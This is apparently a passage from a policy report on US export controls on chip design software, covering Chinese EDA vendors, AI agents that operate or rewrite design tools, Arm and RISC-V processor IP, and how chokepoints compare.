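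Three things limit this opening, though. The American vendors have sold tools for stacked chips for years and develop them with TSMC and Samsung. A router for folded circuits also has to solve the ordinary routing problem within each layer, where Chinese tools are behind. A vendor that builds its product around LogicFolding also depends on one customer's success with it. The phones that Huawei launched in 2026 don't show whether it has succeeded. Their processors include the Kirin 9030, which Huawei was already selling in 2025, so its place in the "Tau Law" range doesn't prove that the chip contains folded circuits.

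### What customers have bought

Xu Zhijun has credited the US restrictions with allowing the Chinese chip industry to grow (Udinmwen, 2026, *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*). On this view, the controls succeeded where Chinese industrial policy had failed, because customers who could no longer buy the better American products turned to local vendors.

That is clearly true of Huawei. Phlexing would have had little chance of developing sign-off tools with a leading chip designer that could still buy Synopsys's. SMIC and other listed organizations are in the same position. Huawei has a political interest in arguing that the restrictions have backfired, but its work with Phlexing is stronger evidence for Xu's point than a statement would be.

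Chinese customers who had a choice seem to have spent most of their extra money on American tools after BIS withdrew its letters in July 2025, perhaps to stock up. Every Chinese designer had just learned that they could lose access to American tools overnight, yet in the following quarter Cadence's Chinese revenue rose by more than half from a year earlier, to about $241 million. Empyrean's was about 304 million yuan ($46 million), hardly more than in the same quarter of 2024.

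Customers take time to test a new tool, so some of the effect may have come later. Empyrean's revenue grew by 30% in the third quarter of 2026, which would be consistent with customers starting trials in 2025 and paying a year later. But the company attributed its growth in the first half of 2026 mainly to technical services rather than software, and growth in services is weaker evidence that designers are replacing American tools.

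Synopsys's revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell by roughly $220 million in fiscal 2025. That is more than Empyrean earned worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, so Empyrean can't have picked up most of the lost business. Some may have gone to Cadence or smaller Chinese vendors, and some probably disappeared when new rules stopped Chinese companies from having certain AI chips made abroad.

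Customers' spending also suggests that they use Chinese tools alongside American ones. Empyrean has more than 700 customers, who paid an annualized average of about $275,000 each in 2026. A fabless company spends that much on tools, IP and verification for two or three engineers. The average includes some large accounts, and many customers are factories or display makers. Easy-Logic's figures are better evidence because it sells only to designers of digital chips. 证券时报网's *301269，宣布重要收购！* (2026) reports that the company has won nearly 100 commercial customers. If all of them had paid in 2025, they would have spent an average of less than $50,000 each, which is the price of a useful addition to the synthesis tool and router that a team already has.

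Sales outside China would be a fairer test of quality, since US controls don't push foreign designers toward Chinese software. Li (2026) suggests in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* that Korean companies might benefit from Empyrean's expansion. If they adopt its digital tools for commercial chips, it will be because of price or performance.

China has had a protected market for design tools before. In the 1980s, Western export restrictions kept advanced design software out of the country, and a state-backed team developed its own system, Panda, which it released in 1993. American vendors entered the market soon afterward with better products, and Panda lost its users. Some of its engineers later helped build Empyrean. A Chinese vendor could lose its users the same way today if they can return to Synopsys or Cadence. This is less likely to happen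 to Phlexing, because Huawei would be unlikely to give up its own tool chain even if BIS took the company off the Entity List.

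## Does AI make chip design software easier to replace?

Chinese vendors are short of experienced developers, and AI agents could do some of their work. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out using other software. If a small team with agents could write a router as good as Synopsys's, export controls on design software would be much less effective. But most of the agents that vendors showed in 2026 only operate existing design tools, so a chip company that uses these agents still needs the tools.

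### Agents that operate existing tools

Suppose the multiply-and-add unit misses its 15-nanosecond clock by 1.1 nanoseconds. An agent can read the timing report, try a faster adder, run synthesis again, check that the unit still computes the same result, and repeat until the unit is fast enough. The engineer then reviews the outcome.

All three leading vendors presented agents of this kind at the industry's main conference in July 2026. Cadence introduced AuraStack, and Siemens added agents that verify their own work to its Fuse system, according to *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026). Synopsys demonstrated an agent that plans tests, runs them and traces failures to their causes. Synopsys (2026) says the agent produces validated RTL up to 50 times faster than "traditional verification workflows" and covers 20% more of the design's behavior.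 That baseline is vague, and "up to" describes the best case. In the same announcement, Synopsys says its analog agents raise productivity by up to three times, but it attributes that gain in a footnote to an automatic layout program.

Most customers will probably see gains closer to those of another Synopsys agent, which cut the time needed to find and fix bugs by 25% to 40% in early evaluations (Synopsys, 2026). Verification takes up to 70% of a chip project's effort. If it takes the full 70% and debugging is half of it, the agent would save 9% to 14% of the project's total effort, compared with 69% for an agent that did all verification 50 times faster.

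The chipmaker AMD has reported larger gains from Synopsys's AI tools. According to Synopsys (2026), AMD's productivity roughly doubled, its time to sign-off halved and its design costs fell by a factor of five. The drop in costs is hard to reconcile with the productivity gain, since doubling productivity would only halve the cost of labor.

PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026) reports Empyrean's claim that AI agents cut one of its design tasks from four weeks to one. If that task came up once in an 18-month project, the three weeks saved would shorten the project by about 4%. The claim is still some evidence that a Chinese vendor can offer the same kind of product as its American rivals.

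In the short run, these agents probably make chip designers more dependent on the tools. An agent can run a synthesis program all night, so it may need more software licenses than an engineer does, and it stops working when the license keys expire. *Run, Read Back, Refine* (2026), which describes an agent that writes scripts for commercial design tools, argues that offline knowledge, such as manuals, can't guarantee a correct script, so the agent has to run each script in the real tool and read the result.

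The same paper also points to a benefit for Chinese vendors. It describes design flows that can't run from end to end as the largest source of lost design time, and proposes that agents write the small scripts that connect the tools. Its agent handles SKILL, Cadence's scripting language, and PyAether, which appears to be the Python interface to Empyrean's analog platform. Agents like this could have saved Huawei some of the work of linking tools from several Chinese companies, but would not have solved the harder problem of two tools calculating different delays for the same wire.

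### Synopsys's plan to work with Chinese models

On September 30, 2026, Synopsys and OpenAI announced GPT-Synopsys, a language model that they will train to use Synopsys's tools as an expert engineer would. OpenAI is licensing the tools for this purpose and will host the model. Customers will buy the model, computing power and software licenses as a bundle, according to Design & Reuse's *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, a copy of the press release.

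OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, so Synopsys would need another partner there. Ravi Subramanian, Synopsys's chief product management officer, told Nikkei Asia that the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to make similar tools for the Chinese market (IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026)). Synopsys has a commercial motive, since Chinese designers might otherwise pair Chinese models with Chinese design tools.

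No export rule described so far forbids such a partnership outright. Whether Synopsys needs an export license depends first on the lab. BIS put Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, on the Entity List in January 2025, so Synopsys would need an export license to supply it with even an ordinary tool. Synopsys could supply an unlisted lab with tools under 3D991 without a license, subject to the controls on use, but would need one for gate-all-around software under 3D006.

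The lab's customers are a harder problem, because Synopsys needs an export license to supply any customer it knows is designing advanced chips for Chinese factories. If the lab ran the tools and sold access to the combined service, Synopsys might see only the lab's name and would have to find out who was designing what. Synopsys could avoid much of this problem by selling the tools directly to each designer, while the lab supplied only the model. This would require little new technology, because Synopsys's agent platform, Autopilot, already accepts models from other companies (Synopsys, 2026). According to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026), the platform includes seven specialized agents and is due for general release by the end of 2026.

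BIS might also worry about what the lab would learn. To train a model to use a synthesis tool, the lab would run the tool on thousands of circuits and record the settings, reports and results. BIS could later block the next license key, but the lab would keep the records and the trained model. Some of the model's skills, such as deciding which timing violation to fix first, would be useful with Empyrean's tools too. A Chinese developer could also use the recorded results as a standard for testing a replacement tool. Synopsys could forbid this use in its contract, though it might have trouble enforcing the ban in China.

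### Agents that rewrite the tools

An agent can also change a design tool's source code. *From Tool Invocation to Source-Mechanism Exploration* (2026) distinguishes this from earlier work, in which language models wrote scripts for a tool or answered questions about it without changing it.

*Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools* (Yu and Ren, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment. Yu and Ren had AI agents modify ABC, an open-source logic synthesis program that researchers have been improving for two decades. The version they used has more than 1.2 million lines of code in about 4,000 files. One agent worked on the order in which ABC applies its optimizations, another on the optimizations themselves, and a third on the step that chooses standard cells. A planning agent decided what to change next. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model well behind today's best.

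After each change, the system compiled ABC and ran an equivalence check on every test circuit. If a circuit's function had changed, the system rejected the new code. Otherwise it ran eight synthesis flows on all the circuits, using the academic ASAP7 kit, and measured their area and timing. It kept improvements and undid changes that made the results worse. A cycle took two to three hours on 87 computers. People stepped in only when more than ten attempts in a row had failed.

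The table gives the average score of each version, which roughly follows circuit area multiplied by delay.

| Version of ABC | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.21 |
| With extensions from earlier research | 1.00 |
| With agents' changes to one of the three parts | 0.957 to 0.988 |
| With agents' changes to all three parts | 0.917 |

The agents improved on an already strengthened version by 8.3%, for about $2,400 in model fees, most of which went to reading the existing code. The extensions, which human researchers had published earlier, account for a larger improvement of 17%. A company that is behind could therefore gain a lot just by having agents find published ideas and build them into its product.

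The 8.3% gain might be smaller on new circuits, because the agents apparently tuned ABC on the same circuits that Yu and Ren used to measure it. The experiment also left out retiming, an optimization that moves registers to balance the delays between them. And because the baseline is open-source software, the comparison does not show how far the improved ABC remains behind Synopsys's synthesis tool.

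Yu and Ren also found that the agents were good at refining ABC's existing methods, for instance by adjusting thresholds that nobody had revisited. The agents failed more often when they tried entirely new algorithms, usually because the code crashed, didn't compile or gave wrong results. Newer models may do better.

Others have applied the approach to layout. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026) reports that agents changed the source code of OpenROAD, an open-source layout program, and in the best cases shortened wires by 5.9% and clock periods by 10%. *Evolution of Optimization Algorithms for Global Placement via Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to generate placement algorithms and improve them over many rounds. *CoEvoP&R* (2026) takes a similar approach to the objectives that a placement program optimizes, adjusting them based on how well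 the router can then connect the cells.

Another system, GR-Evolve, rewrites a router to suit one chip. Synopsys customers can't do this with its router, because Synopsys doesn't share the source code. Huawei might be able to do it with a Chinese router, since it develops tools jointly with Chinese vendors. If agents adapted a mediocre router to a single phone processor, it might do better on that chip than its general quality would suggest.

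### Why agents could rewrite other large programs

AI agents rewrote some very large programs in 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript with about 535,000 lines of code, to Rust in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, with an AI bill of around $120,000, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

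Both teams had a working original, so they could give the old and new programs the same input, and any difference in the output pointed to a mistake. They also had the original's source code, whereas a Chinese vendor doesn't have the source code for Synopsys's tools.

Hobbyists have used agents to reconstruct the code of commercial video games from the finished programs, without the source code. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this work suits agents because a computer can check the result against the original. A Chinese company with an unauthorized copy of American chip-routing software could try the same. The result would infringe the vendor's copyright, which would make it hard to sell abroad. It would also support only the manufacturing processes that the copied version supported, though a company like Huawei might still find it useful for older ones.

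AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs have also appeared, and 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) describes them as mostly functional. That standard may be good enough for a word processor but is too low for a program that prepares a $40 million set of masks.

### What AI could and couldn't shorten

Agents can improve synthesis, placement and routing tools without an original to copy, because a computer can score each attempt. It can check that the netlist still computes the right function, measure the wires and count violations of the layout rules. Agents can therefore work continuously on these tools, including the routers that Chinese vendors most need to improve.

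Wire extraction and timing sign-off tools are harder to replace because they produce the scores used to judge other tools. An agent that writes a new extraction tool needs something more reliable to test it against. One option is a field solver, a slow program that calculates capacitance from the laws of physics. It can produce any number of test cases, but it needs the thickness and material of every layer, information the foundry has. In the earlier timing example, an AI-written tool could reproduce the old kit's resistance exactly and still miss the 25% increase in the factory. Another option is to compare the new tool with an established American one, though Empyrean's place on the Entity List makes that harder.

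AI can speed up some of the work on foundry data. An agent could translate a foundry's Calibre rule file for a Chinese layout checker, then correct the translation until both checkers give the same results on the same layouts. The survey *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) also cites ModelGen, a system in which agents fit transistor models to measurements. But somebody has to make the transistors and measure them first. SMIC can supply such data for its own processes, so AI should help Chinese vendors most with those, but it can't give them TSMC's data.

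Proving new software in manufactured chips will still take time. If a designer tries a new router on an 18-month project and the factory needs two to four months, the first chips arrive 20 to 22 months after the start. AI agents that shorten the project to a year would cut this to 14 to 16 months. Other customers will probably want to see several successful chips before they risk their own.

AI may also make it easier for engineers to switch from a tool they know well to another vendor's. An agent could translate their scripts for the new tool and let them describe what they want in ordinary language, but it would need good documentation. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) calls manuals and report documentation essential training material, and concludes that current general-purpose agents still have major limitations to overcome before chip companies can rely on them.

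### Does AI favor the leaders?

The American vendors can use the same agents on their own code, which is better to begin with. Yu and Ren's results suggest that this matters, since their agents did best where they had good existing methods to refine. Synopsys can also let a model practice freely on its tools, while a Chinese lab would need its permission. Synopsys forecasts that its revenue will grow by 15% to $11.15 billion in fiscal 2027, although many observers expect AI to displace design software. A company's own forecast is weak evidence, but this one gives no sign that customers are about to leave.

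The vendors' advantage in data is smaller than it looks. The most valuable chip designs belong to customers, and Synopsys and OpenAI say they won't train GPT-Synopsys on customers' data. Synopsys owns a large collection of design IP, but Nvidia and Huawei have complete processor designs and records of what went wrong in each. Yu and Ren work in Nvidia's research division, and their experiment suggests that large chip designers may improve design tools themselves. Huawei has the designs, engineers and motive to do the same.

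Computing power matters less for rewriting chip design software than for training AI models. Empyrean could afford Yu and Ren's experiment many times over. Training a specialized model costs much more, but Synopsys's interest in Chinese labs suggests it considers their models good enough for chip design.

Chinese authorities are supporting this work too. *Beijing's AI4Chip plan puts AI to work on EDA, fabs, advanced packaging* (Li, August 2026) describes what local authorities in Beijing call China's first policy dedicated to AI for chips. The policy covers factories, equipment and materials as well as design. That breadth could help tool vendors if it leads factories to share more of their measurements, which agents can't produce by writing code.

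AI could plausibly shorten the work of replacing American tools by years at 28 nanometers, where Chinese factories have long experience and plenty of data. American vendors may still extend their lead at 2 nanometers, even as Chinese tools improve, because they have their own AI agents and TSMC's data.

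## Can processor designs and open instruction sets be controlled?

A chip design company with a full set of design tools still needs a processor. It can license one from Arm, design its own, or start from a published design. The US restricts some of these choices but has little power to restrict others. Debates about them often confuse a processor with its instruction set, the list of commands it can execute.

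### From a manual to a chip

An instruction set architecture defines those commands and the bit patterns that stand for them. In RISC-V, an open instruction set, the pattern

0000000 00010 00001 000 00011 0110011

means "add registers 1 and 2 and put the sum in register 3". Every RISC-V processor treats these 32 bits in the same way, so the same program can run on chips from different companies. But the manual doesn't explain how to build an adder. An engineer who has read all of it still has to decide how many additions the processor can do at once and how it will fetch its data, and then write thousands of lines of RTL.

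That RTL is a processor core. Cores with the same instruction set range from a controller in a light bulb to the main processor of a server. To make a useful chip, a designer adds interface blocks that connect the core to memory, other chips and devices such as a USB drive. A foundry then makes the chip.

| | Example | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set specification | RISC-V manual | Outside the EAR once published |
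| Processor core | Arm's Neoverse V2 | Depends on performance; published cores are outside the EAR |
| Interface block | Memory controller | Usually no export license for an ordinary Chinese customer |
| Finished chip | Server processor, AI chip | Depends on performance, customer and use |

Arm's manual is public too, but a company needs Arm's permission to sell a processor that follows it, whereas nobody needs permission to use RISC-V. A government can therefore pressure users of Arm's instruction set by restricting Arm.

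### Why published designs are outside the rules

The EAR don't apply to technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, which sets out this exclusion, gives examples such as open websites, libraries and conferences that anyone can attend. The exclusion depends on how widely the owner shares the information, regardless of how useful it might be to a foreign army.

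Engineers who write a standard also exchange unpublished drafts. Under BIS's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity*, those exchanges are outside the EAR if the participants intend to publish the resulting standard and the technology is either off the control list or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. Ordinary chip technology under 3E991 qualifies, and the rule also covers some encryption and spacecraft technology. BIS adopted this version in July 2024 after contributors to open standards worried that a technical conversation could be illegal if a company on the Entity List took part, as the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”* explains.

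The results can look odd. Suppose an American engineer and a Huawei engineer both work on a new RISC-V instruction. The American can discuss a draft with Huawei as long as the technology is no more sensitive than 3E991. But if the American emails Huawei the unpublished RTL of a core that uses the instruction, to help with a Huawei product, the American's employer needs an export license. The employer needs no license to post the same RTL on a public website for anyone to use, and Huawei can download it there.

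Companies seldom give away their best cores, so the exclusion leaves most commercial designs under control. BIS can also change the exclusion, and already makes exceptions to it for some encryption software and for computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. A similar exception for processor designs could stop Americans from posting new ones, but it couldn't remove the copies that Chinese companies already have.

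### Arm's Neoverse cores

In December 2022, the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell its most powerful server cores, the Neoverse V series, to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Arm had concluded that the US and Britain would refuse the export licenses, according to Reuters' *U.S., UK export controls hit China's access to Arm's chip designs* (2022), which describes no public refusal by either government.

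Neoverse also has an N series, which Arm optimizes for energy efficiency, and an E series for throughput, as Clarke explains in *ARM declines to license Neoverse V series to Alibaba*. Alibaba already used N2 cores in its own server processor, the Yitian 710, so it lost the chance to move up to the faster V series.

Both British and American export rules applied to Arm's V-series designs. Arm is a British company, and Britain's control list follows the lists of international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025), a notice from the UK's licensing office. The Verge Today's *China alibaba arm chips sale blocked us uk export controls* (2022) reports that Arm told the Financial Times the designs were "US origin" technology covered by Wassenaar. Arm designs many of its fastest cores in Texas, so it needed American approval as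 well.

An instruction set can have a different origin from a core that implements it. In 2019, after the US put Huawei on the Entity List, Arm concluded that its instruction set was of British origin and that it could keep licensing the set to Huawei. Huawei's engineers could then design their own cores for it. An American export rule can therefore block a particular Arm core but leave a capable customer free to design another that runs the same programs.

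The press reports said only that the V series' performance was too high, without naming a measure. One well-known possibility is Adjusted Peak Performance, which the US introduced for computers in 2006. It is based on calculations with 64-bit numbers and gives extra weight to vector supercomputers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). But it rates whole machines, and even a chip with 128 Neoverse V2 cores at 3 gigahertz would score less than 2 weighted teraflops, well below the limits for computers.

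A better fit is control list entry 3E002, which the US took from Wassenaar and which covers the technology for processor cores themselves. One of its tests is whether a core can produce more than four 64-bit floating-point results per clock cycle. A Neoverse core calculates in vector units, each of which handles several numbers side by side. If a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one result, the figures are:

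| Core | Vector units | 64-bit results per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Neoverse N2 | 2 units of 128 bits | 4 |
| Neoverse V1 | 2 units of 256 bits | 8 |
| Neoverse V2 | 4 units of 128 bits | 8 |

By this count, the N2 is exactly at the limit and both V-series cores are at twice the limit, which matches reports of which cores Alibaba could and couldn't get. This explanation is still an inference, because Arm and the two governments have not published their reasoning.

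If this is the right test, chip designers can get around it fairly easily. A server chip with 128 N2 cores produces 512 results per cycle, the same as one with 64 V2 cores at the same clock speed. The extra cores take up chip area and don't help a program that can use only one core at a time, but a cloud company serving thousands of customers at once may accept those drawbacks.

Arm's account suggests that its Chinese customers have accepted less powerful processor cores. In its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), for the year to March 2026, Arm says that it still needs American and British export licenses to supply certain processors to China and that these can be difficult to obtain. But it says the restrictions have had no material effect on its business, because it licenses other cores below the thresholds to Chinese customers. Arm's revenue is weak evidence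 of how much performance those customers lost, though.

### Selling the chip but not the design

In March 2026, Arm introduced its own finished server processor, the AGI CPU, built around Neoverse V3 cores. By July, the processor had several customers in the US and China, according to Arm (2026). Traders Union's *Arm says AI CPU export curbs to China would be hard* reports that one of them is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

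A Chinese company can thus buy a chip full of V-series cores even though it would have trouble licensing the design of one. There is some logic to this, because chips come in a fixed number, go out of date in a few years and have to be replaced by buying more. A company that licenses the core design can put it on its own chips, combine it with its own AI circuits and learn from the RTL how Arm solved difficult problems.

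Finished processors may become harder to sell. AI agents run much of their work on general-purpose processors, so these chips matter more to the AI race than they did when BIS wrote its rules for AI chips in 2022. Rene Haas, Arm's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that it would be hard to ban only the processors useful for AI, because the same chips do almost everything else. "CPUs are kind of like oil," he told Cherney in *Arm Holdings CEO says US would have difficulty banning AI CPU chip*. Arm had just started selling such a chip and had an obvious interest in the conclusion. But Haas's technical point is sound, because a server processor has no single feature that separates AI work from running a database.

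The US already restricts exports of specialized AI chips, but in January 2026 it relaxed its policy for some of them. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS now reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from the US to China more favorably if a laboratory in the US tests the chips first. Chips shipped from other countries still face a presumption of denial.

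### Interface blocks and the 2025 letters

The control list entry for most design IP, 3E991, covers technology for developing, producing or using certain less sensitive electronics, according to the wording in Base's *ECCN 3E991*. It doesn't mention processors or memory controllers. BIS applied it to the design IP in the Cadence case, and the letters of May 2025 temporarily required Cadence and Siemens to get a license to export anything in this class to China.

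There is no public sign that Arm received such a letter. During those weeks, a Shanghai designer of 28-nanometer chips could probably still license a small Arm core, but not a Cadence memory controller. The designer would have had to buy the controller elsewhere or write its own.

Some blocks of a chip are harder to design than others. The digital part of a memory controller is ordinary RTL code, which a competent team can write from the published memory standard. The other part, called the PHY, sends and receives the electrical signals. It is largely an analog circuit, laid out by hand for one foundry process and tested in silicon. At billions of bits per second, small timing or voltage errors corrupt the data, so customers want a PHY that has already worked in someone else's chip.

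A Synopsys PHY for TSMC's 5-nanometer process is therefore useless at SMIC, whose transistors and metal layers are different. American suppliers can hardly develop one for SMIC's advanced lines, so Chinese companies have to. That makes fast interface blocks a better target for controls than a small processor core, which has many substitutes, some of them free. AI chips need these blocks more than most chips do, because they move large amounts of data to and from memory. But this pressure also weakens with time, because once a Chinese supplier has a working PHY for an SMIC process, it can sell the block to every other customer of that process.

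### RISC-V and its move to Switzerland

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started RISC-V in 2010 because they wanted an instruction set that students and companies could use freely. The name builds on the term RISC, for "reduced instruction set computer", which Berkeley's David Patterson and Carlo Séquin coined around 1980, according to a talk by the chip company Esperanto Technologies (2024). A RISC processor has a small set of simple commands, which make it easier to design.

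American and allied companies set up a foundation in 2015 to maintain the RISC-V standard. In March 2020 it moved from the US to Switzerland and became RISC-V International, partly to protect itself from geopolitics, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The specification was already outside US rules because it had been published, so the move mainly put the organization itself, including its decisions on membership and new versions, outside the direct jurisdiction of BIS.

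In October 2023, members of Congress, including Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for restrictions on RISC-V. One proposal would require any American person or company to get an export license before working with Chinese organizations on RISC-V, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Do RISC-V restrictions signal the failure of the US export controls* (2023). Marco Rubio, then a senator, argued that China was developing open-source chip architecture "to dodge our sanctions", as Evertiq reported. Eighteen lawmakers wrote to the Commerce Department in November.

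The department replied the following April that it was reviewing the risks. Callista Redmond, who ran RISC-V International, had already responded to the first proposals by pointing out that no company or country controls the standard, according to Tom's Hardware's *US investigates China's access to RISC-V*.

That review appears to have produced no restriction on RISC-V. Three months after the department's reply, BIS instead issued the July 2024 rule that keeps most work on open standards outside the EAR. In September 2025, Senator Mark Warner (2025) was still asking BIS to consider acting on American contributions to RISC-V and similar projects. Congress has since concentrated on other measures, such as the bills described in Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (November 2026), which would, among other things, give Congress more power over AI chip exports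 and make companies track where the chips are.

### What Chinese companies do with RISC-V

Most RISC-V chips are small and cheap. Espressif, a Shanghai company, puts RISC-V cores in Wi-Fi chips for lamps, plugs and other household devices. RISC-V appeals to designers of such chips because they pay no royalty and can leave out anything the device doesn't need.

At the other end, Alibaba, which couldn't get Arm's V series, develops the XuanTie line of RISC-V cores, the fastest of which are meant for servers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences leads another project, XiangShan, and publishes its cores as open source.

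Developers of both usually describe speed with SPECint2006, a set of twelve programs that includes a compiler and a chess player. The score is how many times faster a processor runs them, on average, than a Sun workstation from the 1990s. The recent XiangShan design, Kunminghu, aims for about 45 at 3 gigahertz, or 15 per gigahertz. Alibaba gave the same 15 per gigahertz for its C930, which it announced in early 2025. In March 2026 it announced the C950, with a score above 70 at 3.2 gigahertz, or about 22 per gigahertz.

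Apple's 2020 iPhone processor scored a little over 60 in independent tests. If Alibaba's figure holds up, the best Chinese RISC-V core roughly matches the best phone processor from about six years earlier and is fast enough to be useful in servers. The comparison is rough because compilers and memory affect the scores, SPEC retired this version of the test in 2018, and developers choose the conditions when they test their own cores.

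Clock speed also depends on the factory. If the C950 could reach only 2.6 gigahertz on an older SMIC process, its score would drop from 70 to about 57. No instruction set can make up for that, so limited access to foundries holds back Chinese RISC-V processors just as it does Chinese Arm processors. Sophgo, a Chinese company that sold a 64-core RISC-V server processor with XuanTie cores, could still use RISC-V after it lost TSMC as its foundry. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024, after finding that a chip the company had ordered matched one in a Huawei AI processor, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei.

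Software is RISC-V's other weak point. Arm says more than 22 million developers write for its processors. Much server and phone software now runs on RISC-V, but companies have spent far less time tuning it for RISC-V than for Arm, and a fast core is of little use to a bank whose database vendor doesn't support it. That helps explain why Chinese companies with access to Arm still use it for their most important products, such as Xiaomi's XRING O1 chip. For these companies, RISC-V is mostly a backup, which would become much more valuable if the US or UK government cut off their access to Arm.

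### Would it help to keep American engineers out?

The argument for control is that RISC-V gives Chinese companies a replacement for Arm and x86, which American or British license decisions could deny them. American companies such as Nvidia, Qualcomm and Google help write the RISC-V specification and the compilers and operating systems that make it useful, and Chinese companies get the results for free. Warner makes this case, and adds that American firms supported open standards largely to avoid paying license fees to one another.

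In July 2025, Nvidia announced at a RISC-V conference in Shanghai that it was adapting CUDA, the software platform for its AI chips, to computers with RISC-V main processors. Until then, a Chinese server with Nvidia chips also needed an Arm or x86 processor. The work helps Nvidia sell more chips and makes Alibaba's RISC-V server cores more useful.

CSET nevertheless thinks that controls on RISC-V have a weak legal basis and could backfire. BIS can't stop a Swiss organization from publishing, or Chinese companies from taking part. Its only clear option is to restrict what American firms and citizens do there. CSET also argued that RISC-V did not yet threaten export controls, since AI chips mostly use instruction sets that their designers develop in-house. That argument has weakened since general-purpose processors became part of the competition over AI, and CSET itself expected that ordinary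 processors might one day cross the control thresholds.

Open instruction sets are hard to control in practice because a published standard can't be recalled. If every American left RISC-V International tomorrow, Chinese engineers would still have the manual, the compilers and many open cores, some of the best of which are Chinese. They would lose future American help. That would matter somewhat for software, where a lot of work remains, but much less for core design, where Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences no longer depend on American expertise. CSET doubts that an American withdrawal would hold China back much.

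A departure could also split the standard, and something similar has already happened on a small scale. Alibaba built several XuanTie cores around a draft of RISC-V's vector instructions, but the final version, approved in 2021, used some of the bit patterns differently. A program compiled for the final version could fail on those cores, so developers had to prepare separate builds or leave the vector unit idle. With two rival standards bodies, such conflicts could spread to every new feature. China's market is large enough to sustain its own branch, and exporters in other countries might have to support both branches.

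Controls on RISC-V would also hurt American firms. When BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, many American companies withdrew from standards meetings that Huawei attended because they weren't sure what they could legally discuss. BIS then spent five years writing and widening exemptions to bring them back. CSET expects that similar limits on RISC-V would push some startups abroad and some larger companies back to proprietary instruction sets. The remaining members, including Chinese companies that are among the largest, would decide on new instructions for AI without them.

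On balance, restricting RISC-V looks likely to do more harm than good. The strongest argument for restrictions is that if BIS ever wants to cut China off from Arm, it would prefer that RISC-V software still be immature. Slowing that software by a year or two could matter then. But the US still lets Chinese customers license most Arm cores, and it makes little sense to accept the harm now to protect a measure that nobody has adopted.

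### Narrower proposals

Warner's request is more limited than McCaul's. Chinese firms hold nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board, and two of them, Huawei and the processor designer Phytium, are on the Entity List. Warner wants BIS to consider using its "deemed export" authority, which covers technology released to foreign citizens inside the US, when American firms contribute to projects that such companies help govern.

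This authority covers only technology that is subject to the EAR. Published specifications and most drafts for open standards are not, so BIS would first have to narrow the July 2024 exemption. Many contributors also work from other countries, where the ordinary export rules would apply instead. And a company could easily satisfy a test based on board seats without losing access to the technology. Huawei, for example, could give up its seat and still read every draft that other members see.

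The proposal makes more sense as a way to influence the organization. If American companies had to leave as long as listed firms sat on the board, the other members would have a reason to remove those firms. That might reduce Chinese influence over the standard, which is a large part of Warner's concern. The proposal could also fail badly, because members might decide they need Huawei more than they need some of the American companies.

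Warner also asks for guidance to American companies on which open projects to join and how to use technology from them. This would cost little, but it wouldn't keep any technology from China. Companies could at least check contributions for deliberate weaknesses and agree among themselves to keep enough engineers in important working groups. CSET goes further and suggests that the US help its own firms use RISC-V and work on the standard, so that they benefit from it at least as much as Chinese firms do.

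BIS could also restrict private help rather than work on the public standard. An American consultant might spend six months making an unpublished Chinese server core faster, which would help that company far more than a comment on a public draft. This work already requires an export license if the consultant supplies controlled technology and the customer is on the Entity List. A license requirement for US persons could also cover unlisted companies and advice based on the consultant's general experience, much as the October 2022 rules did for work on advanced chip production.

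Such a rule would leave public collaboration intact, and BIS could limit it to cores above a performance threshold like the one in 3E002. The rule would be hard to enforce because advice leaves few traces and BIS would have to distinguish it from normal contact between suppliers and customers. Its value would depend on how many Americans still do this kind of work for Chinese companies, and there is little public evidence on that.

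## Are design tools a stronger chokepoint than chipmaking equipment?

Controls on chipmaking equipment give the United States and its allies more power than controls on design tools over how many advanced chips China produces. Washington can cut off design tools within days, without asking an ally, and at a modest cost to American companies, but the effect builds slowly and then fades as Chinese customers find substitutes.

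### What makes a good chokepoint

A chokepoint is a supply that a rival needs and can't soon replace, and that one country or a few allies can withhold. According to *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma* (Kleinhans, 2022), the perfect chokepoint for policymakers is a product that the whole industry depends on, that very few companies make (ideally one), and whose market is very hard to enter.

The standard example of an equipment chokepoint is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Lithography machines use light to print each layer of a chip on the wafer, and the very short wavelength of EUV light allows finer patterns. ASML and its 5,000 suppliers, about 200 of them critical, took most of two decades to develop EUV machines. Each machine costs about $250 million and has more than 100,000 parts, according to *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked*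 (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). The Netherlands has restricted exports of EUV machines since 2019.

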